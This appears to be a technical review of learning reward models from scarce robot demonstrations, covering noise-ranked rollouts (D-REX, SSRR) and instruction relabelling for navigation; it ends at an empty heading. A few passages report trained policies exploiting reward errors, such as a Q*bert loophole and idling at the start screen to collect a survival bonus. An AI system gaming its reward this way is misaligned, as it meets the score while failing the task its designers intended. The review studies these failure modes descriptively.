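# Data augmentation for learning reward models from scarce expert demonstrations

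## How a reward is learned from demonstrations, and what a small set leaves out

A reward model is a learned function that takes a record of behaviour and a goal and returns a score for how well the behaviour meets the goal. Engineers use these scores to sort successful attempts from failed ones, and in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Writing the scoring rule by hand is often hard. Even peg insertion from camera images needs a non-trivial reward function (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Engineers can instead learn the rule from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of an expert carrying out the task. For robot arms the expert is usually a person steering the arm with hand controls, so demonstrations are slow to collect and researchers often have few. Data augmentation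 enlarges such a set by altering the data already in it. Researchers change the images, reword the goals, relabel failed attempts, turn successes into failures or generate new attempts.

A small demonstration set might contain five videos of a robot arm opening a kitchen drawer, each about ten seconds long and paired with the instruction "open the drawer". In every video the arm starts at rest, reaches for the handle, grips it and pulls. Each recording is a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. A policy is the rule or network that chooses actions, and a trajectory produced by running a policy is a rollout.

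With recorded arm commands, engineers could skip the reward and train a policy to copy the expert, which is called behaviour cloning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) write its objective as maximising the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the log-probability that the policy $\pi$ gives to the expert's action $a$ in state $s$. However, behaviour cloning doesn't produce a score for judging new attempts.

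### Three training objectives

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. Its maximum-entropy form treats the expert as someone who usually, though not always, picks high-reward behaviour. In a world without randomness, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)}{Z_\theta},$$

where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the trajectory, and $Z_\theta$ is the sum of $\exp R_\theta$ over every feasible trajectory. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the demonstrations probable. Suppose the arm could do only three things, open the drawer, wave about or stay still, with total rewards of 2, 0 and 0. The probability of opening is then $e^2/(e^2+1+1)$, about 0.79, and training can raise it either by scoring the opening higher or by scoring the other two lower. Both pressures appear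 in the gradient of the log-likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ that Gleave and Toyer derive:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

The five videos supply the first term. The second is an average over the behaviour that the current reward would produce, so the method needs rollouts or some estimate of them. (Where outcomes are partly random, this simple formula treats a lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, and Gleave and Toyer recommend a version based on causal entropy instead.)

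Nobody can sum over every feasible motion of a real arm. The adversarial form gets round $Z_\theta$ with a discriminator, a classifier that separates expert from policy behaviour:

$$D_\theta(s,a)=\sigma\big(f_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the reward being learned and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Training alternates between two steps. First, the discriminator learns to give high values to the demonstrations and low values to the rollouts. Then the policy learns to maximise $\log D_\theta-\log(1-D_\theta)$, which simplifies to $f_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the learned reward plus a bonus for keeping the actions varied. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, and $f_\theta$ equals the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the usual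 choice in that state. Gleave and Toyer note that training is not guaranteed to reach this point. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a simpler related method, drops the discriminator's special structure and computes the reward from an ordinary classifier, for instance as $-\log(1-D(s))$.

A success classifier skips the contest with a policy. Given a set $\mathcal{D}_E$ of successes and a set $\mathcal{D}_F$ of failures, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, write its loss as

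$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_E}\left[-\log R(s)\right]+(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_F}\left[-\log(1-R(s))\right],$$

where $R(s)$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\eta$ is the proportion of successes. A success that scores 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, and a success that scores 0.1 adds about 2.3. The five drawer videos fill $\mathcal{D}_E$ and leave $\mathcal{D}_F$ empty.

Progress regression needs no failures at all. It assumes that an expert advances steadily, and labels frame $t$ of a demonstration of length $T$ with the elapsed fraction $t/T$. For $N$ videos, where video $i$ has length $T_i$, the model minimises

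$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\left(R_\theta(o_{1:t},g)-\frac{t}{T_i}\right)^2,$$

where $o_{1:t}$ are the frames so far and $g$ is the instruction. The frame halfway through a drawer video gets the label 0.5, whatever it shows. The labels cost nothing, which explains much of the method's appeal in robotics; ReWiND, a reward-learning method from 2025, builds on them.

### Rewards that the five videos cannot tell apart

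By the last frame of each drawer video, ten seconds have passed, the arm is in a different position, and the drawer is open. A reward model could base its score on any one of these changes and still score every last frame high and every first frame low. The table gives the final score under each scoring rule, first for the demonstrations and then for some attempts not in the five videos.

| Attempt | "Time has passed" | "The arm moved" | "The drawer is open" |
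|---|---|---|---|
| The five demonstrations | about 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arm reaches, grip slips, drawer stays shut (10 s) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arm stays still (10 s) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm opens the drawer quickly (4 s) | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Progress regression even favours the wrong rule, counting frames, because the label climbs towards 0.5 while the arm is still reaching and the drawer has not moved. A score that followed the drawer alone would stay at 0 throughout the reach.

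More drawer videos of the same kind would not remove all the ambiguity, because part of it is inherent in inferring a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that the set is large even when the whole policy is known. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists some of the reasons. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which behaviour is optimal. One policy can also be optimal under two rewards that represent different goals. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the possible rewards, preferring the one that most separates the observed policy from worse ones.

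Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward keep the best policy the same in every environment. Apart from positive rescaling, one may add a shaping term, which gives

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward and $\phi$ is any function of the state. Let $\phi$ be the closeness of the gripper to the drawer handle. The arm earns a little for approaching and pays it back on retreating. Summed with discounting over an unending episode, the extra terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and on nothing that the arm does. Any other change may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. A bonus for movement as such is a change of that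 riskier sort, since an arm could collect it by waving for ever.

A learned reward need not equal the true one. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if the aim is an optimal policy, any reward with the same optimal policies will do. Differences between the learned and true rewards do damage only when they change the policy. Gleave and Toyer observe that these differences may show up only in states that no demonstration visits, and the slipped grip is one such state.

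Five videos fall well short of the full expert policy that the theory assumes. They show perhaps one kitchen, in one light, with one drawer, so a model may associate success with the grain of the wood. They all have the same instruction, so a model can fit them while ignoring language. It will then give the same high score under "close the drawer", or fail on "pull out the top drawer" because the words are new. The videos also contain no failures, which would distinguish the columns of the table. Adversarial training uses the policy's own rollouts as negative examples, which helps while that policy is bad. A classifier needs failures from another source, and plain progress regression uses none.

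Adding a different kind of data can remove some of the ambiguity about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives this as a reason to combine data sources, since each may carry reward information that another lacks. Augmentation is an attempt to get some of that benefit without collecting more data.

### Memorised frames and altered images

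A flexible network can fit a handful of videos even more easily, by memorising every expert frame and giving 0 to everything else. Żołna and colleagues (2020) describe how such a reward model reaches a perfect training score. Their method, Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), learns a reward by contrasting a small expert set with a large pool of unlabelled attempts, scores all the data with it, and trains a policy on the result without running the robot. The expert sets held 161 to 298 of 8,000 episodes on simulated block-manipulation tasks and far fewer on some standard control tasks, down to a single episode for a swimming fish.

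Żołna and colleagues took two general precautions against memorising. They altered every image that went into the reward model during training, and they trained it on only half of the unlabelled pool. To see what a fully memorised reward would do, they also trained a policy with a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for all others. On a block-sliding task, this policy had an average return of 58, compared with 173 for the learned reward with both precautions and 312 for the true reward. On a banana-stacking task, the returns were 208, 232 and 300. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the image changes, because the version with fixed labels also lacked the learned model and the data split. The precautions were not enough by themselves, since cloning only the expert episodes returned 181 on the sliding task, more than the learned reward did. Their method, ORIL, exceeded that,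 with 214, only after a further correction for successes in the unlabelled pool, which the plain loss treats as failures.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) ran a better test of image augmentation in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, an earlier paper that ORIL drew on. They trained discriminators on 100 human demonstrations per task. They randomly changed the images' brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated them, added noise, and sometimes switched off a camera. They then removed all these augmentations and recorded the best task reward, out of a maximum of 200, that the policies reached in 12 hours of training. "TRAIL" is their method, and the baseline is GAIL with early stopping of the robot's episodes.

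| Task | Method | With image changes | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | Baseline | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lift a block | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| Lift a block, two extra blocks present | Baseline | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lift a block, two extra blocks present | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

With the extra blocks, TRAIL succeeded only when the images were augmented, while augmentation did little for the baseline. The baseline discriminator had memorised the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations, so it could tell expert from robot by the layout of the table. Changing the brightness leaves that layout intact, and cropping or rotating the image moves all the blocks together, so their relative positions stay the same. Blurring the positions more strongly would not solve the problem either, because a useful reward depends on where the target block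 is.

TRAIL penalizes the discriminator when it can distinguish the first ten frames of expert episodes from the first ten frames of the robot's episodes. These frames come before any progress on the task, so differences between them are irrelevant to it. Żołna and colleagues tested the learned reward on 25 demonstrations held out of training. The baseline discriminator's scores approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the held-out ones, which means it mistook new expert behavior for the robot's. TRAIL scored both sets similarly. Both discriminators were trained on augmented images, so the difference between them is due to the penalty. The evidence that image augmentation helps comes from the reward that the policies earned.

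### What an augmentation assumes

Augmentation adds an assumption about the true reward, but it can't add a drawer that the videos don't show. Let $y(\tau,g)$ be the true score of trajectory $\tau$ under goal $g$, and let $A$ be an alteration of the pair. One possible assumption is that the alteration leaves the score unchanged, $y(A(\tau,g))=y(\tau,g)$, as when someone dims the picture or rewords the instruction. The other is that it lowers the score, $y(A(\tau,g))<y(\tau,g)$, as when someone swaps "open the drawer" for "close the drawer" and keeps the video. An alteration that lowers the score produces a negative example, a pair of behaviour and goal that should score low.

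Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates*, set a related standard for training policies. A step of experience is valid if the environment could produce it and its reward matches the reward function. They use only alterations that keep steps valid, because data inconsistent with the environment can harm learning. The reward function is available in their setting, so a program can compute the correct reward for an altered step, whereas someone still learning the reward has to assume it.

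If augmentation treats two examples as equivalent when they differ in a way that matters to the task, the model learns to ignore that difference. Mirroring the videos doubles the set, and the label stays correct if the task is "open the drawer" but not if it is "open the left drawer". Recolouring the images causes the same problem for "open the red drawer". Adding more copies makes this worse because they all repeat the error.

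False negatives, which are successes labeled as failures, can lower the reward a classifier learns for correct behavior. If the same pair of video and instruction appears $n_1$ times as a success and $n_0$ times as a failure, the classifier's loss on it is $-n_1\log R-n_0\log(1-R)$, which is smallest at $R=n_1/(n_1+n_0)$. Suppose a program is meant to write a wrong instruction for each of the five videos but produces "pull the drawer open" every time. A model that treats this phrase as equivalent to the original instruction has five successes and five failures for the same task, so its loss is smallest when it gives a properly opened drawer a score of 0.5. A model that distinguishes the two phrases can fit all ten labels by learning that "pull" means failure.

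### Hindsight experience replay

Failed attempts can also supply training examples. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reuses them by changing the goal after the fact. In one of its examples, each action flips one bit in a row, and the policy receives $-1$ at every step until the row matches a target. If the row starts at 000, the target is 111, and the policy flips the second bit and then the third, the attempt ends at 011 with $-1$ for both steps. Nothing in that record shows how to do better. Storing a second copy of the attempt with 011 as the target gives the second step 0 instead of $-1$, so this copy is an example of how to reach 011.

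A standard learning algorithm could handle rows of up to 13 bits by itself and up to 50 with relabelled attempts. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested relabelling on three tasks with a simulated robot arm: pushing a box, sliding a puck and picking up an object. Their base algorithm solved none of these without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it.

The method needs a rule that turns any state into a goal which that state satisfies. The rule is trivial for bits, and for a pushed box it reads off the box's position. The method also takes the reward function as given and uses it to recompute the reward after the goal changes, so its results concern policies. In reward learning, changing the goal supplies examples for learning the reward itself. If an arm misses the drawer and knocks over a cup, the attempt becomes a positive example for "knock over the cup". But Zhou and Small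 (2021) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* that a state is not easily converted into a sentence. Another model has to write the description, and if it writes "pick up the cup" for this attempt, a failure enters the training set as a success.

### Measuring the reward and measuring the policy

Researchers compare a reward model's scores with reference labels in several ways. Mean absolute error is the average distance between score and label, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i|\hat{y}_i-y_i|$ for $n$ scores $\hat{y}_i$ and labels $y_i$. Rank correlation measures only how well the order of the scores matches the order of the labels. The usual version, Spearman's, is $1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$ when there are no ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's rank by score and its rank by label. It ranges from $-1$ for reversed order to 1 for perfect order. Area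 under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve applies when the labels are just success and failure. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2, the success has the higher score in three of the four pairs and the area is 0.75.

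The choice of test data matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Suppose the drawer videos last 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5 and 11 seconds, and a useless model scores each frame as seconds elapsed divided by ten. Against the $t/T$ labels, its mean absolute error averaged over the videos is 0.03, compared with 0.25 for a constant guess of 0.5. Its rank correlation within each video is 1. But if the test data are ten-second attempts, half of which end with the drawer still shut, the model gives them all the same final score, so the area under the curve is 0.5, no better than chance.

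Many papers instead report the success rate of a policy trained on the learned reward. This rate matters in practice, but it depends on the learning algorithm and the task as well as the reward. It can also fall when training continues long enough for the policy to exploit errors in the reward, which is called over-optimisation.

Policy success can make a reward look better than it is. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a fixed positive reward at every step is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Żołna and colleagues ran a similar check in the TRAIL experiments, with a reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every frame from the robot, however well it did. The policy, which also had the demonstrations in its training data, still reached about half of TRAIL's reward on the simple lifting task.

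A learned reward can also train a better policy than the true task reward. In the same experiments, a policy trained on the true reward, which it received only after completing the task, solved one of four manipulation tasks. Policies trained on TRAIL's learned reward reached expert level on all four, because that reward guided them before they had ever succeeded.

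## Adding noise to a copied policy to obtain ranked trajectories: D-REX (2019)

Engineers who have no failures to learn from can produce some by making a copy of the expert behave worse, as Brown, Goo and Niekum did in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019). Their method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
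2. Run this clone at several noise levels. At level $\epsilon$ it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its own choice of action otherwise.
3. For any two rollouts with different noise levels, label the one with less noise as better.
4. Fit a reward model to these labels, and train a new policy on that reward.

In the drawer example, a clone at $\epsilon=0.1$ might usually open the drawer, at 0.5 it would fumble, and at 1 the arm would only twitch. Nobody has to watch or judge the rollouts. The reward-fitting step comes from T-REX, an earlier method that requires demonstrations someone has already ranked. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

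### The ranking loss

Take two rollouts, $\tau_i$ with more noise and $\tau_j$ with less, and let $S_i$ and $S_j$ be the total rewards that the model gives them. The loss on this pair is

$$-\log\frac{e^{S_j}}{e^{S_i}+e^{S_j}}.$$

The fraction is the model's probability that $\tau_j$ is the better rollout. Suppose each rollout has three frames, and the model assigns them rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the less noisy rollout (1.5 in total) and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 in the other (0.5 in total). The fraction is then $e^{1.5}/(e^{0.5}+e^{1.5})$, about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the totals were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. A constant reward gives equal totals and a loss of 0.69 on every pair of equal length, so training moves away from it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning cannot rule out a constant reward.

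The rankings also conflict with the wrong rules for the drawer. "Time has passed" gives equal totals to rollouts of equal length, and "the arm moved" gives a flailing arm at least as much as a competent one. But random actions also make motion jerky, so a model that sees several frames at once could fit the labels by rewarding smoothness. It would then give a high score to an arm that glided past the handle. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes what such methods train as a "noise-averse reward model", and the labels guarantee little more than that aversion to noise.

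### Why rankings narrow the set of possible rewards

Brown and colleagues argue for rankings by first noting that an optimal demonstration doesn't show which of the worse outcomes is preferable. Suppose an attempt can leave a drawer open, shut or broken. A reward of 1 for open and 0 for the other two makes the expert optimal, but it treats a shut drawer and a broken one as equally bad. This matters only when the robot meets a drawer it cannot open. A reward that fits the ranking "open, then shut, then broken" must give each outcome a different value.

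For the general case, they write the reward as $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state and $w$ a list of weights. If $\Phi_\pi$ is the discounted total of features that policy $\pi$ collects on average, its expected return is $w\cdot\Phi_\pi$. Knowing that $\pi^*$ is optimal gives one constraint for each other policy:

$$w\cdot(\Phi_{\pi^*}-\Phi_\pi)\ge 0.$$

A full ranking keeps all of these and adds $w\cdot(\Phi_{\pi_1}-\Phi_{\pi_2})\ge 0$ whenever $\pi_1$ ranks above $\pi_2$. The extra constraints can only shrink the set of possible rewards or leave it unchanged. Under some simplifying assumptions, a comparison picked at random from all the true ones removes half of the remaining wrong rewards. Removing a proportion $x$ of the wrong rewards then takes $\log_2\frac{1}{1-x}$ comparisons, so seven are enough to remove 99%.

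Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample such comparisons without knowing the true reward, and they offer noise as a practical substitute. This substitute is much weaker because every noise comparison compares the clone with a more random version of itself, so thousands of them may all rule out the same wrong rewards. A mislabelled comparison can also rule out the true reward.

Fitting a ranking loss guarantees even less than satisfying every constraint. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) constructed datasets from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far it falls short of optimal. The best policy under any reward consistent with those limits was nearly optimal. But the best policy under a reward fitted with a D-REX-type ranking loss fell short by a fixed amount, however tight the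 limits were.

Brown and colleagues also worked out how accurate a learned reward must be for the new policy to beat the demonstrator. If the weights' absolute values sum to at most 1, success is certain when the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible return exceeds

$$\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error of the reward in any state and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference in any feature total between the new policy and the best one. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of only 0.01 per state adds 2 to the required shortfall. A mediocre demonstrator is therefore easier to beat with an imperfect reward, and the experiments used mediocre demonstrators.

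### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

The demonstrations came from partly trained reinforcement learning programs. Brown and colleagues used a single demonstration of 1,000 steps for each of two simulated robots, Hopper and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, and ten demonstrations for each of seven Atari games. They generated 100 noisy rollouts per task from the clones, then cut the rollouts into short snippets and paired the snippets to get 15,000 training pairs for each robot and 40,000 for each game. They also masked the on-screen scores to keep them out of the reward model's input.

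The table gives average true scores. The D-REX figures come from the best of three training runs. The last column gives scores for a policy that received a reward of 1 at every step, a check that Brown and colleagues reported only for the Atari games.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
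| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 9 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task but Pong. It also beat GAIL, the adversarial method, on every task but Pong and Hopper, where GAIL scored 2,700. However, rewarding survival alone beat the best demonstration on three of the seven games, and on Q*bert the D-REX policy got its score by exploiting a known loophole in the game. Enduro and Seaquest provide the clearest evidence that the learned reward held information about the task, because a player can survive indefinitely in both games by doing nothing, and rewarding survival alone earned almost no points. The same comparison with a survival reward was most needed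 on Hopper, because a fixed reward per step already produces passable hopping.

At first, the learned rewards on Atari often included a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies collected it by sitting at the start screen. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them below all other trajectories. They had to come up with this kind of failure themselves because random actions had not produced it.

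The D-REX paper tests the learned reward by plotting predicted returns against true returns, including for unseen trajectories from better-trained policies. It describes the correlation as relatively strong on most tasks but gives no coefficients.

### Does more noise mean worse behaviour?

On average it did in these experiments. Brown and colleagues ran each clone at rising noise levels, with 5 rollouts per level for the robots and 20 for the games, and the mean score fell almost steadily to that of a random policy. They also give a simple calculation. If the clone picks the right action with probability $\beta$ and there are many possible actions, a rollout of $T$ steps contains about

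$$T\big(1-\beta(1-\epsilon)\big)$$

wrong actions. With 100 steps and $\beta=0.8$, that is 20 wrong actions at $\epsilon=0$, 60 at 0.5 and 100 at 1.

The calculation counts every mistake equally. A random twitch does no harm while the arm hangs in free space, but the same twitch during the grip makes the arm lose hold of the drawer, so a rollout at noise level 0.5 can succeed where one at 0.3 fails. Brown and colleagues partly allowed for this in the robot experiments by discarding pairs of noisy rollouts whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made training more stable.

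Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, make the same point about timing and add that noise cannot produce behaviour much worse than random. A simulated cheetah taking random actions stays roughly where it is, which is better than running steadily backwards. Noisy rollouts contain no examples of competent movement towards the wrong goal, so the labels don't directly constrain the reward for such behaviour. This is a serious gap in a reward meant to judge a robot's real attempts, because a trained policy is more likely to reach steadily for the wrong drawer than to move erratically.

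The assumption is even less reliable in longer tasks. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) applied D-REX to a simulated game of capture-the-flag between teams of boats, and the learned reward tracked gains and losses in the game poorly. On Atari, D-REX takes the snippet from the less noisy rollout at the same point in the game as the snippet from the noisier one, or later, which favours rewards that rise with time. In a game that a team can lose, this may label the end of a defeat as better than the start of a worse defeat, when the score was still level.

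### Fitting a curve to the noise: self-supervised reward regression

D-REX's labels record which of two rollouts is better but not by how much. The loss treats a pair at noise levels 0 and 0.3 the same as a pair at 0 and 1, even if performance barely drops in one case and collapses in the other. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argued that the choice rule behind the ranking loss rests on incorrect assumptions and replaced the rankings with numerical targets.

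Their method, SSRR, starts with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations, which yields a first policy and a rough reward. They run that policy at 21 noise levels, score the rollouts with the rough reward, and fit an S-shaped curve to the scores:

$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\eta-x_0))}+y_0,$$

where $\eta$ is the noise level and $c$, $k$, $x_0$ and $y_0$ are fitted constants. A new reward model then learns to give each rollout a total equal to the curve's value at its noise level, by minimising the squared difference. If the curve reads 100 at no noise, 90 at 0.2 and 20 at 0.6, the model learns a gap of 10 and a gap of 70, where D-REX would have had two identical labels. The curve also smooths out errors that the rough reward makes on single rollouts. It can't correct an error that grows steadily with noise, because the rough reward is its only evidence about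 performance.

The quality of SSRR's reward can depend heavily on the adversarial step. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Chen and colleagues report a correlation with the true reward of 0.615 with the standard version of that step and 0.970 with a modified version called Noisy-AIRL. On HalfCheetah, the choice made little difference, with correlations of 0.917 and 0.941.

D-REX also depends on its starting point, a cloned policy that must be clearly better than random. A policy cloned from one or a few demonstrations may not be that good.

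Chen and colleagues (2021) kept the curve but made rollouts worse in other ways, such as giving the first policy fewer demonstrations or forcing most of its network weights towards zero. The correlations below are averages over five trials. For the last column, they trained a policy on the reward with the highest correlation in those trials and divided the policy's true score by the best demonstration's.

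| Task | How the rollouts got worse | Correlation with true reward | Policy score relative to best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random actions (SSRR with Noisy-AIRL) | 0.941 | 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah | Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Sparser network | 0.996 | 6.4 |
| Ant | Random actions (SSRR with Noisy-AIRL) | 0.970 | 2.5 |
| Ant | Fewer demonstrations | 0.941 | 0.6 |
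| Ant | Sparser network | 0.741 | 0.6 |

Two of the HalfCheetah rewards have almost the same correlation, but one produced a policy five times as good as the other's. A correlation over a fixed set of rollouts does not cover the states that a new policy reaches as it trains on the reward, so even a correlation of 0.94 does not guarantee that the reward is safe to optimise. Chen and colleagues left the cause of the failures on Ant for later work.

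It is also unclear how much the curve itself contributes. According to the summary in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023), later experiments suggested that SSRR succeeds mainly because it ranks noisier trajectories as worse, which D-REX already did.

### Later uses of noisy rollouts

Both methods learn a reward for one task at a time and take no instructions. Newer work has mostly moved to models that take a goal described in words, but some methods still use ranking by noise as a component. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) runs the noisy clone inside a network that predicts the effects of actions, so the real robot never has to fail. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) uses D-REX unchanged to turn demonstrated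 routes into a reward.

Crowley and colleagues also ranked rollouts by noise level, but they discarded every pair in which the less noisy rollout had a lower score or a worse result. With this and other changes, their learned reward followed the true score in capture-the-flag much more closely than D-REX's did. The filter needs a scoring rule from the user, which D-REX was designed to do without. Their evidence also covers only the reward and not a policy trained on it, because the boats they later raced on a river ran the cloned policy.

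Other recent methods use noise but don't rank whole rollouts by how much was added. *RoVer* (2025) perturbs an expert's action and trains a reward model to prefer changes that move it back towards the original. *PROF* (2025) uses noisy trajectories to choose among reward functions written by a language model. It adds no noise to the final step of each trajectory, because doing so could turn a success into a failure or the reverse. *DenseReward* (2026) constructs several kinds of failure, including jittery robot executions that receive a reduced reward.

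## Generated instructions and relabelled routes in indoor navigation: LangGoalIRL (2020)

D-REX learns one reward for one task. A household robot needs a reward that changes with the instruction, so that the same route through a house scores high for "go to the kitchen" and low for "go to the bedroom". LangGoalIRL, a method by Zhou and Small, learns such a reward from directions that people wrote for routes through real buildings. It enlarges the training set with a second network that generates an instruction for a given route. This network can produce new wordings for an expert's route and can also describe routes the policy took.

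### Earlier rewards for template instructions

Two earlier methods learned rewards from commands generated from templates. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) used simulated houses and commands of the form "go to X" and "move X to Y". Its method, language-conditioned reward learning (LC-RL), trains a single reward network on all tasks by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The dataset had 1,413 tasks in 76 houses, with 10 demonstrations for each training task. During training, a solver with a full map of each house computed the exact optimal policy for the current reward.

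With that solver, policies from the learned reward succeeded on 67% of the training tasks, 52% of new tasks in the same houses and 36% of tasks in new houses. A cloned policy succeeded on 40%, 20% and 8.5%, respectively. GAIL with the same solver matched LC-RL on the training tasks but reached only 28% in new houses.

LC-RL's reward was much less useful without a map. When Fu and colleagues optimised it by trial and error, using the standard algorithm DQN, success in new houses fell to 8%. Poor exploration explains part of this, since a reward fitted directly to the true one reached only 9%. They then used the map to add a shaping term that guided the learner towards the goal. Success in new houses rose to 57.5% with the directly fitted reward but only to 15% with LC-RL's, so the LC-RL reward was also part of the problem. Fu and colleagues suggest that it contained small false peaks. An exact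 solver ignores these because the reward at the goal is larger, but a learner that has never reached the goal gets stuck on them. The LC-RL reward also often rewarded the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) used a grid world in which an agent moves coloured blocks, with 990 instructions from a formal grammar. Its method, AGILE, trains a discriminator to predict whether a single state fulfils an instruction. The positive examples are finished states from an expert, and the negative examples are states that the policy reached. As the policy improves, more of these "negatives" are really successes, so AGILE ranks them by the discriminator's current score and discards the highest-scoring ones. Discarding 75% worked best.

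Bahdanau and colleagues had programmed the true reward for this task, so they could check the learned reward against it. The learned reward's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. However, the policy needed more than 100,000 pairs of instruction and finished state to perform best, and with 8,000 it succeeded 60% of the time.

### The Room-2-Room task

Human directions are longer and less regular than templates. Zhou and Small used Room-2-Room, a dataset built from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, including homes, offices, churches and hotels. The agent sees the full panorama from its current viewpoint and either stops or moves to one of up to 13 neighbouring viewpoints. Each of the 7,189 routes is the shortest path between two viewpoints, and three paid annotators wrote directions for each one. The directions average 29 words. For one route, the first annotator told the agent to stop by a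 purple wall, the second directed it towards green sofas, and the third mentioned a television.

The training set has 14,025 instructions from 61 buildings. Zhou and Small tested on 1,020 instructions for other routes in those buildings ("seen") and 2,349 instructions from 11 new buildings ("unseen"). An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within three metres of the goal. Neither the policy nor the reward model receives the goal's position, so both have to rely on the instruction.

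LangGoalIRL uses the adversarial objective, with the instruction $G$ as an extra input to the reward and to a learned shaping term. The state summarises everything the agent has seen on its route so far. The reward and shaping networks use attention to weight the words of the instruction by their relevance to the current state. The policy's learning algorithm reuses old rollouts from a buffer, and the discriminator takes its negative examples from the same buffer.

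### A network that writes instructions

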